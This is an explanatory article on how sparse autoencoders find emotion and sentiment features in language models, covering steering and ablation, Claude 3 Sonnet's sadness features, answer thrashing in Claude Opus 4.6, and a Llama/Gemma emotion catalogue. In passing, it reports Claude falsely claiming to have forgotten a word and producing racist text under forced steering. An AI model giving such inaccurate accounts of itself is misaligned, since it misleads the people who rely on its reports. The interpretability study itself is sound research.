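# Emotion and sentiment features found by sparse autoencoders in language models

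## How a sparse autoencoder finds features and how they get their names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a very large set. Some features respond to fear, sadness, joy or the general positivity of a text. Researchers have reported such features in Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and other models. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used SAE features to investigate why models recognise fear fairly well but disgust badly.

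A "sadness feature" is named for what it does. It activates on certain texts and may push the model's output in certain ways. The name does not indicate whether the model feels anything.

### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the vector is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 36 layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

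Later layers receive the output of earlier layers only through the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the stream as a bottleneck because one layer's output is usually a small fraction of it, so an error in that output does little damage, while a large error in the stream itself badly harms the model's predictions. Shu and colleagues chose the residual stream for their emotion work because it collects the outputs of all the other components.

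A single neuron, meaning one number in the model's activity, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept such as sadness. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the standard explanation, which is that a model represents more features than it has directions to put them in, so it has to store them in overlapping directions. This is called superposition. A model with three numbers can keep three concepts apart by giving each its own number. To hold five, it has to give each concept a direction that runs across several of the numbers, so any one number can go up for more than one concept. This works fairly well as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once. But when a researcher changes one neuron, the change disturbs several concepts together, with side effects that are hard to predict.

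### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Write x for the residual-stream vector at one token, n numbers long. An encoder turns x into a much longer list f of M activations, one for each feature, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constant offsets b and c. Each row of E detects one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activity when it fires. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. For example, the SAEs that the Qwen Team released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for Qwen3-8B have 64K features for a stream of 4,096 numbers, and only 50 or 100 of the features are active at any token, depending on the version.

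The quantity that training makes as small as possible, the loss, has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a constant λ, so a larger λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Without this penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct x in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty favours directions that recur across texts, a few of which together can explain an activation. Whether these directions are the model's own concepts is an empirical question that Lieberum and colleagues list among the open problems.

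Early SAEs used a plain ReLU for σ, which sets negative entries to zero, together with an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of f and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a positive threshold for each feature, sets entries below it to zero, and leaves larger entries unchanged. TopK puts the same limit on the number of active features for every token, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. Both avoid a drawback of the L1 penalty, which penalizes how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires, and so shrinks every activation.

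No SAE reconstructs the stream perfectly. Lieberum and colleagues measure the effect of this error by replacing x with x̂ while the model runs and recording how much its next-token predictions worsen. Wider SAEs, which have more features, do better at a given level of sparsity, but they also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones.

### A small example

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers and an SAE with five features has been trained to reconstruct it. At the last token of a sentence about a widow who keeps her husband's coat in the hall, the stream is x = (3.1, 5.1, 1.6). To keep the arithmetic short, let each feature's encoder row equal its decoder direction, and let the SAE use JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 for every feature.

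| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder offset | Score before the threshold | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sadness" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.94 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "past tense" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −2.34 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "weather" | (1, 0, 0) | −2.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "legal text" | (0, 0, 1) | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| "recipes" | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The score for "sadness" is 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 5.1 − 0.94 = 5.0, and the others follow in the same way. Two features survive the threshold, and the decoder adds them up:

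x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 5.2, 1.6)

This reconstruction differs from x by 0.1 in each of the first two numbers, a squared error of 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for the two active features adds another 0.02, for a loss of 0.04. A plain ReLU would have kept "weather" active at 0.2. The reconstruction would then be (3.2, 5.2, 1.6), with the same squared error, but at the same penalty per feature, the third active feature would raise the loss to 0.05.

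The second number of the stream also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. "Sadness" contributes 4.0 to its rebuilt value of 5.2, and "past tense" contributes 1.2. Someone who watched only that number would see it rise for both features and couldn't tell which one had raised it.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features that have index numbers but no names. The features are named afterwards. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) traces the naming procedure to a handful of papers from 2023, and nearly all later work has adopted it.

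A researcher runs the model and the SAE over a large body of text and records the passages that activate each feature most strongly. A person or, far more often, another language model then reads these passages, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short label describing what they have in common.

Researchers then score the label by giving a language model only the label and some new text and asking it to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If the toy feature fires at 0, 0, 5, 3 and 0 on five tokens, and a model given the label "sadness" predicts 0, 1, 4, 4 and 0, the correlation is 0.93. Human raters can also judge whether a feature's top passages make sense together. Lieberum and colleagues report both kinds of evaluation for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, and neither showed much difference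 between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. The choice of variant therefore probably has little effect on how interpretable a feature looks.

This procedure can produce different labels for the same feature. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists feature 2405 in an SAE on GPT-2 Small, an early and very small OpenAI model. The feature fires on about one in 12,500 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled it "words related to emotions", and GPT-4o mini labeled it "references to emotion and emotional experiences". If the second label is right, the feature should fire on a description of someone weeping at a graveside even when it contains no emotion words, which it should not do if the first is right. The first, narrower label is more likely to be right, because this SAE takes its input near the very start of the network, where the model has done little to combine words into meanings.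 Top-activating passages alone may not show which label is right, because passages full of emotion words tend to be about emotional experiences too.

Researchers can also start with a concept. They collect texts that show some property and texts that lack it, then look for the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups. *Qwen-Scope* describes this contrastive method as the main alternative to automatic labelling. Shu and colleagues began with a similar method. They took 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotion, discarded features that fired on fewer than 1% of the texts, and, for each of six emotions, kept the features in the top 10% by average activation. These features are named after the dataset's categories.

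Both routes use only inputs. The passages, the description and the score all concern when the feature fires, and neither route tests what happens when the feature is changed. Liu and Deng therefore call such interpretation correlational. A label may predict firing very well even if the feature has an unexpected effect on the output, or almost none, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give examples in which strong steering contradicts the label.

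### Four ways to test what a feature does

Researchers commonly use four tools to study a feature's effects. In the formulas, z is the feature's activation at a token, d is its decoder direction, x is the residual stream, and x′ is the residual stream after the intervention.

**Ablation** sets the feature's activation to zero, which amounts to subtracting its contribution:

x′ = x − zd

In the toy case, x′ = (3.1, 5.1, 1.6) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.1, 1.1, 1.6). The model then continues its computation from the altered stream, and the researcher records how the output changes. Shu and colleagues end their prompt with "the emotion implied is:" and measure how much the logit for the emotion's name changes. If a correct answer of "sadness" changes to something else, that answer depended on the feature.

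**Activation patching** copies the feature's activation from one text into the run on another. With z* for the activation on the source text and z for the activation on the receiving text,

x′ = x + (z* − z)d

Suppose the receiving text is neutral, with x = (0.5, 1.0, 2.0), and "sadness" does not fire on it. Copying in the 5 from the widow's sentence gives (0.5, 1.0, 2.0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.5, 5.0, 2.0). If the model now labels the text's emotion as sadness, the feature is sufficient to produce that answer, at least in that context. A feature can pass one of these two tests and fail the other. For example, when several features carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, even though copying it into another text has a clear effect.

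**Steering** adds a multiple of the decoder direction while the model writes, whether or not the feature would have fired by itself:

x′ = x + αd

With α = 10 the toy stream becomes (9.1, 13.1, 1.6). Its length grows from about 6.2 to 16.0, and the added vector is longer than the original stream. The size of α therefore means little without the usual length of the stream. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, each at the layer they steered. A coefficient of 10 is more than a quarter of the stream's length in that Llama model and less than 1% in Qwen. This explains why *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) can report strengths between 200 and 1,200 for emotion features in a 9B Gemma model, although these are many times the length of the Llama stream. Some experiments multiply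 the existing activation instead. Doubling an activation of 5 adds another 5d, the same as steering with α = 5, but doubling an activation of zero adds nothing.

**The logit lens** needs no text at all. It projects the decoder direction onto the vocabulary:

ℓ = U norm(d)

Here U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and ℓ holds one score per token. If we leave out the rescaling in the toy case, and the unembedding has the row (0.5, 1.0, 0) for "tears" and (−1.0, 0.2, 0.3) for "party", the "sadness" direction scores 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 on "tears" and −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44 on "party". It therefore makes "tears" more likely and "party" less likely. For the GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia, the top tokens are " emotion" at 1.19 and " emotions" at 1.15. Further down, the list has "gratification" and "feelings", but also fragments such as "ulkan" that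 have no visible connection with the label.

The logit lens, which interprets a feature from the weights alone, predicts a real effect when it gives a clear reading, but often it doesn't give one. Liu and Deng selected features whose top tokens form a coherent group, such as one in Gemma 2 9B that promotes "positive", "favorable" and "triumphant", and ablated them on the text where each fires most. Across Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ablation moved the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of matched size. By the same criterion, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models they studied have a coherent group of output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share is close to zero in the first layers and passes 50% only at the last. The lens captures only the direct path from feature to vocabulary,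 and a feature may affect the output by changing what later layers attend to.

### Features and emotion vectors

Much of the research on emotion in language models uses no SAE. It works with emotion vectors. To build one for sadness, a researcher collects texts about sadness and texts about other things, averages the model's activations over each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(x over sad texts) − mean(x over other texts)

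The result is a direction in the same residual stream, and one can steer with it the same way as with a decoder direction. The two are therefore easy to confuse, and a phrase like "the model's sadness direction" could refer to either.

Researchers use emotion labels to build an emotion vector, so they can produce one for any emotion they name, even if the model does not distinguish that emotion from others. An SAE is trained on ordinary text without emotion labels, and it learns a sadness feature only if that direction helps reconstruct the model's activations with few active features. Finding one is therefore some evidence that the model itself represents sadness as a unit. The evidence is weaker when the researcher has searched tens of thousands of features with a labelled dataset, because a search that large will nearly always turn up some match.

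An emotion vector also includes any other difference between the two groups of texts. If the toy model's average is (2.5, 5.0, 2.6) on sad texts and (0.7, 1.4, 1.0) on the others, the difference is v = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6), which is exactly 3 × "sadness" + 2 × "past tense". The past tense is included because the sad texts happened to be mostly memories, and the vector doesn't separate it from sadness. An SAE can separate them if enough of its training text has one without the other. But an average draws on everything the model does with sadness, including parts that an SAE spreads over many features or fails to rebuild.

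Hybrids also exist. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) describes an "emotion space" for Llama 3 8B with 13,107 dimensions, where each dimension is a distinct SAE feature. It also steers Gemma 2 9B with vectors derived from a space of the same kind. Because such a vector combines SAE features, a result obtained with it isn't evidence about any single feature.

### The public SAE releases

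Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power and storage. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Most academic work on emotion features therefore relies on a few public releases. Google's first set covers Gemma 2, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers Llama 3.1 8B. The interpretability company Goodfire published two more SAEs for Llama models, described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The table lists the residual-stream SAEs. "Base" means a model that has only learned to continue text, and "chat" means a version trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

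| Release | Model | Layers | Width (number of features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, base | all 26 | 16K and 65K; up to 1M at some layers |
| | Gemma 2 9B, base | all 42 | 16K and 131K; up to 1M at some layers |
| | Gemma 2 27B, base | 10, 22, 34 | 131K |
| | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 9, 20, 31 | 16K and 131K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | all | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers |
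| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | all 32 | 32K and 128K |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 19 | 65K, about 91 active at a time |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | 50 | about 121 active at a time |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from 1.7B to 35B, all base except Qwen3.5-27B | all | 32K to 128K |

Researchers often apply an SAE trained on a base model to the chat version of the same model, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did for two of their three models. There is decent evidence that this works. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the chat model. The base-trained SAEs harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than the chat-trained ones, though their reconstruction error was somewhat higher. They suggest that chat training mostly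 changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

Chat training could add representations of interest to emotion research, such as one of the assistant's own tone or state. An SAE trained only on the base model would not have been trained on such a representation, and may spread it over unrelated features or leave it in the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues dealt with this by training their base SAEs further on the chat models' own responses to users' prompts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use.

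## Emotion features reported in Claude

Anthropic's interpretability researchers first showed that SAEs could find meaningful features in a small one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. A few of the features the paper describes concern emotion, and one worked example traces how the model infers that a person is sad.

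The three SAEs were trained on the residual stream halfway through the model and have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. All use a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the stream. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The largest therefore has only about 12 million working features. Each feature's name gives its SAE and an index number, so 1M/781220 is a feature in the smallest.

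### What the emotion features respond to

Templeton and colleagues looked mainly for features relevant to safety and didn't survey emotions. The features related to emotion are scattered through their paper.

| Feature | Description | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/781220 | Sadness, crying, grief and related distress | Ablated it on one prompt |
| 1M/22623 | A need or desire to be alone | Ablated it on one prompt |
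| 1M/284095 | Internal conflicts and dilemmas | Steered with it on one prompt |
| (no number given) | Hatred and slurs | Steered with it |
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy, or relating to someone else's experience | Showed its top passages |
| 1M/741533 | Suddenly feeling uneasy about a situation | Listed it |
| 1M/620196 | A positive but insincere answer to "how are you?" | Found it active on questions about the model |
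| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency | Found it active on questions about the model |

The paper describes no feature for joy, anger or disgust, but this is weak evidence that the model lacks such features. Even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

The passages that activate the sadness feature most strongly include descriptions of people "drenched in sorrow", a boy being asked why he is crying, and a woman who has just lost her husband. Another explains that a drop of water under the eye means that a drawn face is crying. The passages contain emotion words, outward signs of emotion and events that cause it, often together, so they can't show which of these is needed to activate the feature.

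Templeton and colleagues describe one feature as representing empathy, but also call it a "yeah, me too" feature. In the passages that activate it most strongly, speakers say that they too are orphans, or drink, or wear braces. "Me too" fits these passages better than "empathy", since people can have these things in common without sharing a feeling.

The researchers steer the model by clamping a feature, which works like activation patching except that they choose the value and hold it at every token. They give the value as a multiple of the feature's maximum over the SAE's training data, and they usually had to exceed that maximum to see an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, while clamping sets only one. Values around 100 times the maximum typically produced nonsense.

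In one test, researchers told Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do. Claude normally claimed to have forgotten it, and the internal-conflict feature was active just before that answer. When the researchers clamped the feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Clamping a separate feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The internal-conflict feature can therefore change an answer, but greater candour isn't an obvious sign of inner conflict. The features closest to it in direction range from balancing trade-offs and legal conflict to guilt, reluctance and emotional struggle, but the emotional part of its label remains untested.

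When Templeton and colleagues set the hatred feature to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist tirades and condemning itself for writing them. They found the self-criticism unnerving and thought it suggested an internal conflict of sorts. It could also come from Claude's safety training, which discourages such text. They point out that the experiment forces the model to write what it was trained to resist, and doesn't show what it would write in normal operation.

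The researchers also tested whether this kind of steering requires an SAE. For seven cases in which a feature had worked, none of them involving an emotion, they built a comparison vector by subtraction, the method used for emotion vectors, but from only one or two examples of the concept. Two of these vectors steered the model about as well as the feature, and five gave no useful result. The researchers acknowledge that vectors made from more examples may work as well as features or better. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used emotion vectors to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

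### How Claude 3 Sonnet completes "John feels"

The best evidence in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that an emotion feature contributes to Claude's output comes from one short prompt:

John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels

The completion is "sad", and the researchers use "happy" as the alternative. The prompt doesn't name an emotion, so the model has to work out John's state from the quotation and then find a word for the feeling that usually goes with it.

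With up to a few hundred features active at each token, Templeton and colleagues needed a quick way to find those that matter. They compute each feature's attribution, an estimate of how far the lead of "sad" over "happy" would fall if the feature were off. The lead is the difference between the two logits. Its gradient, g, gives the change in the lead for a small change in each number of the residual stream at the middle layer. Then, for a feature with activation z and decoder direction d,

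attribution = z (d · g)

In the earlier toy SAE, "sadness" fires at 5 with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "past tense" fires at 2 with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). If g = (0.2, 0.3, −0.1), the attribution of "sadness" is 5 × (0.12 + 0.24) = 1.8, and that of "past tense" is 2 × (0.18 − 0.08) = 0.2. A feature whose direction is at right angles to g would have an attribution of zero, however strongly it fired.

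Attribution treats the rest of the network as linear even though it is nonlinear, so the researchers also ablated the features one at a time at each token and recorded how far the lead fell. This takes a separate run for every active feature at every token, probably a few thousand for this sentence. They ablated every active feature on this prompt and on a second one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Attribution correlated with the ablation effects at about 0.81, but activation strength correlated with them at only 0.12, so the most strongly active features are often not the ones that affect the answer.

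The same two features ranked highest by attribution and by ablation. Feature 1M/22623, for the desire to be alone, is active from the word "alone" onwards. The sadness feature, 1M/781220, is active on "John feels". Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model has partly predicted John's mood by the middle layer, and that later layers still draw on what he said. Ranking by activation is less useful. If we leave out the features that fire on the marker at the start of the text, the desire to be alone again comes first. The next two features respond to "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and to the word "alone".

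The researchers report the order of the ablation effects but not their size, and they don't report that removing either feature changed the answer to "happy". A feature can have the largest ablation effect without its removal changing the answer. For example, if "sad" leads "happy" by 3 logits (odds of about 20 to 1) and ablating the sadness feature reduces that lead by 1.8, "sad" still leads by 1.2 logits, or odds of about 3.3 to 1.

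The choice of "happy" as the alternative also limits the result. It brings out features that favour an unpleasant feeling over a pleasant one, which could include a feature for unpleasant feelings in general as well as one for sadness. Repeating the test with "angry" or "tired" in place of "happy" would help to distinguish the two. On the Bryant prompt, the researchers found that changing the alternative changed which features ranked highest.

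"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports a further check for the Bryant prompt but not for the John prompt. The original Bryant prompt asked for the capital of the state where he played, and a feature for California had a large effect. When the prompt asked for his team's biggest rival instead, that feature had little effect, as expected. A comparable check for John would change the prompt so that he says he wants to throw a party.

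The sadness feature might instead fire only because "sad" is the next word. Two observations count somewhat against this: the feature is also active on "John", where the next word is "feels", and some of its top passages are about people who are already crying or mourning. On balance, the example is decent evidence that the feature responds to an emotion that the text implies without naming. That emotion is a character's, so the example isn't evidence about Claude's own operative emotion.

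### Questions about the model itself

Templeton and colleagues looked for features that fire when someone asks Claude about itself. They used four questions: what it is like to be the model, what is going on in its head, how it is doing, and how it feels. They collected the features that fired most strongly across the four and dropped any that also fired on a question about the day's weather.

The paper lists twelve features. One fires when someone says "I'm fine" or gives another positive but insincere reply. Another fires on statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency. Several concern familiar ideas about AI and other not-quite-human beings, such as androids, ghosts, souls, and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Others concern entrapment, service work, and fictional characters who realise they are fictional. A few concern grammar, such as negation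 and first-person pronouns.

None of the twelve features represents an emotion that the speaker has. The "I'm fine" feature comes closest, but it need not mean that Claude is concealing a bad mood. One of the questions was "How are you doing?", and "I'm fine" is the stock reply to that question in ordinary text, sincere or not. Templeton and colleagues offer a similarly mundane explanation for the emotion-related features, suggesting that the model may use them to tell a user that it has no emotions. They report no ablation or steering for any of the twelve and consider it unclear how the model uses them.

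The weather question is also a weak control. It is the only one of the five questions that isn't about a mind, so the features left after the comparison may respond to talk of minds in general. Asking how John is doing and how John feels would have better tested whether they concern Claude in particular. The SAEs' training text also contained none of the formatted human-assistant dialogue that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude, so these SAEs, like those trained on a base model, may have no feature for the assistant's own state.

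### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

By 2026 Anthropic was using SAE features to examine new models before release. It publishes the results of its pre-release tests in system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a study of "answer thrashing", in which the model computes one answer but keeps writing another. Anthropic's researchers saw this behavior during training, as they had with the previous model, Opus 4.5.

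In the main example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It derives the correct answer, 24, but writes 48, notices the mistake, and writes 48 again. It repeats this for some time, partly in capital letters, and at one point writes that a demon has possessed it, before submitting 48.

Anthropic attributes this to a faulty answer key. The training data gave the answer as 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48, and this habit competed with the calculation. Two tools support this explanation. An attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that contributed to it, led from the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. An activation oracle, which is a language model that describes another model's activations in words, was applied to a token in the problem statement and described a classic geometry problem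 with a standard answer of 48. Together they make a fairly convincing case that the model had memorised the wrong answer, and neither involves an emotion feature.

The emotion features come from a separate part of the analysis. Anthropic describes three that were active during answer thrashing:

| Feature | Where it was active | How often | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic and anxiety | Answer thrashing, and many other long chains of thought with no expressed distress | About 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes | None reported |
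| Self-deprecating acknowledgement of errors | Many answer-thrashing transcripts | No figure | None reported |
| Frustration | Some answer-thrashing episodes, and others where the model is stuck on a hard problem | No figure | None reported |

In a reinforcement learning episode, the model attempts a training task once and receives a reward based on the result. The 0.5% figure, or one episode in 200, is an estimate that counts only activations "in a non-spurious context". Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which activations were spurious.

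The figure also has no comparison group. Anthropic doesn't report how common answer thrashing is, what share of thrashing episodes activate the panic feature, or what share of equally long episodes without thrashing activate it. Suppose one episode in 2,000 contains thrashing and the feature fires on all of those episodes. In 100,000 episodes, it would fire on 500, and only 50 of those would contain thrashing. Because the feature also fires on many other long chains of thought, its activity alone is a poor sign that the model is thrashing.

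The episodes with no expressed distress are the most informative because the panic feature fires in them too. This suggests that it probably responds to more than panicked prose, such as writing in capitals or complaints about demons. It may respond to the situation, such as a long run of failed attempts, or the model may be using the concept of panic without putting it into words. The activations don't distinguish between these explanations. Episodes from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, are also relevant to this question.

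The frustration feature raises a similar problem. Anthropic illustrates it with a transcript in which the model tries to evaluate an integral, I, but its algebra leads back to I = I. The model exclaims that it has found another tautology, then calls the result amazing. These words could express amusement or even delight about as easily as exasperation. "Being stuck" would describe the situation at least as well as "frustration".

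The labels of all three features are based on their top passages and the tokens they promote most, and neither shows that the panic feature contributed to the capital letters or the switching between answers. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic's researchers ran a causal experiment on the model's awareness that it is being tested. They built vectors by subtracting the model's activations on paired prompts, reduced its activity along those vectors, and measured how its behaviour changed. As a control, they did the same with vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These vectors are not SAE features, but the same design could be used to test the panic feature. If researchers suppressed that feature during answer thrashing, the model might settle on 24 sooner, or it might keep switching answers with fewer complaints.

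The researchers also compared SAE features between checkpoints of the model's later training to find those whose activity had changed most. Anthropic's examples concern fictional AIs, factual uncertainty, scepticism about supernatural claims, and spiritual content. Anthropic doesn't report whether training on wrong answers made the panic feature more active.

Before release, Anthropic also interviewed three instances of Opus 4.6, and the model described answer thrashing as a plausible candidate for a bad experience. This adds little to the evidence from the features, because Anthropic had shown two of the three instances a draft of the system card, its published constitution for Claude, or both. The researchers saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use, and they don't expect it to arise often outside training.

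### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has released neither the weights of these models nor the SAEs. For Claude 3 Sonnet it also withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots.

For each feature in their paper, Templeton and colleagues published the passages that activate it most strongly and a larger random sample of other activations, all from public text collections. Readers can use these to partly test the labels for themselves. For the sadness feature, a reader could count how many passages contain an emotion word and how many describe only tears or a loss, then check whether the proportions change where the feature activates weakly.

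Labels usually come from a feature's strongest activations and may not fit the weaker ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* fires mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. The original researchers found something similar when they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, none of them an emotion feature. The labels fitted strong activations well and weaker ones less well. A label such as "sadness" may therefore be accurate for the top passages but less accurate at the strength with which the feature fires on "John feels".

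Outsiders can't run new text through these SAEs, so they can't repeat the John experiment with "angry" as the alternative or look for other features that also respond to sadness. Anthropic has confirmed that its users can't manipulate features the way its researchers do. The public evidence for Opus 4.6 is even more limited: top passages and promoted tokens, a few transcripts, and the estimate of 0.5%.

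They can, however, run the John prompt on a model with open weights and a public SAE, such as Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope. If features for solitude and sadness also ranked highest there, that would suggest that language models commonly learn this inference. A different ranking would not refute the result for Claude, since the models and their SAEs differ in many ways.

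## Emotion features found in Llama and Gemma

Outside researchers have used the public SAEs for Llama and Gemma to search for emotion features, and have published feature numbers that others can check. The fullest catalogue is probably in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, a May 2026 preprint by João Presa and Sávio Teles de Oliveira of the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. They studied the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 15, and Gemma 2 9B, at layer 20. Both layers are near the middle of their models, and both SAEs have 131,072 features.

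Presa and Oliveira look for features that make the model write about an emotion, which they call "naming-gates". Their labels describe a feature's effect on the model's output, whereas Anthropic's labels for Claude 3 Sonnet describe the passages that activate a feature. Adding their anger feature to the residual stream makes a scene angry, but this doesn't show whether the feature also activates on angry text.

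### A search in three stages

Presa and Oliveira begin the search with the logit lens. For each emotion, they list words such as "anger", "fury", "wrath" and "outrage", then average every feature's scores on those words. This takes seconds for the whole SAE. They keep the 15 features with the highest averages, or 30 if the first attempt fails.

A language model, Qwen3-235B, then reads the 25 tokens that each candidate promotes most and rates from 1 to 10 how well they fit the emotion. In some runs, it is also instructed to give lower ratings for tokens that lean towards a neighbouring emotion. This instruction changed which feature was chosen for sadness in Gemma, where a candidate rated 10 had produced boredom at moderate strengths. Its replacement, feature 10429, produced sadness at all four strengths tested.

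Finally, they steer with the best one or two candidates while the model writes a short scene. Five language models, including the Qwen model that rated the tokens, each label the scene with one of twelve emotions. The scene counts for an emotion if at least three of the five choose it. To qualify, a feature is supposed to produce its target emotion in at least four of seven scenes, and no other single emotion in more than one.

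In the notation used earlier, the steering step is

x′ = x + α d/‖d‖

so α is the length of the added vector. The first twelve Llama features needed an α between 8 and 14, and the Gemma features needed between 200 and 1,200. Presa and Oliveira attribute this gap mainly to the decoder directions, which all have length 1 in the Gemma SAE but vary in the Llama one. But their formula divides by that length, so the longer residual streams of Gemma models, noted earlier, are the likelier reason.

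### The catalogue

The search produced a feature for each of twelve emotions in both models. The table shows ten of them. The fourth column gives the number of Llama scenes that the judges assigned to the target emotion.

| Emotion | Llama feature | Tokens it promotes most | Llama scenes | Gemma feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26040 | "wrath", "glare", "demanding", the Chinese character for anger | 5 of 5 | 2973 |
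| Calmness | 61555 | "calm", "peace", "quiet", "peaceful" | 3 of 3 | 116215 |
| Embarrassment | 108100 | "embarrassment", "shame", "humiliation" | 4 of 5 | 73267 |
| Boredom | 39496 | "boring", "boredom", "bored", "bore" | 3 of 3 | 81304 |
| Excitement | 18432 | "excitement", "excited", "excit" | 3 of 3 | 69590 |
| Confusion | 88159 | "clarify", "misconception", "confusion" | 3 of 3 | 98404 |
| Awe | 115327 | "atmospheric", "feeling", "impact", "maj" | 3 of 3 | 59843 |
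| Sadness | 86564 | Mostly unreadable fragments | 5 of 5 | 10429 |
| Satisfaction | 111614 | "-fully", "-edly", "-ful" | 7 of 7 | 80649 |
| Horror | 5109 | "-lessly", "-fully", "-fulness" | 7 of 7 | 87450 |

The other two emotions are amusement and aesthetic appreciation. In Gemma, all twelve features produced their target in two scenes out of two.

Some emotions have more than one feature in Llama. Presa and Oliveira found three for calmness and two each for boredom, excitement and confusion. One of the excitement features relates more to anticipation and preparation, and one of the boredom features seems to contrast boredom with entertainment.

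The confusion result is less certain than the others. Presa and Oliveira also steered Llama with two randomly chosen features, and the judges assigned six of seven scenes from one of them to confusion because the text was incoherent. A feature that only made the text incoherent, and was assigned to confusion at the same rate, would score three out of three about 63% of the time. The best evidence that feature 88159 represents confusion is therefore the list of words it promotes.

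### Emotion words, atmospheres and word endings

Presa and Oliveira divide the Llama features into three kinds according to the tokens they promote.

**Lexical** features promote words for the emotion itself. Seven of the twelve features are lexical, including those for anger, calmness, embarrassment and boredom. The embarrassment feature is the clearest example, since its eight most promoted tokens are all forms of "embarrass", "shame" or "humiliate".

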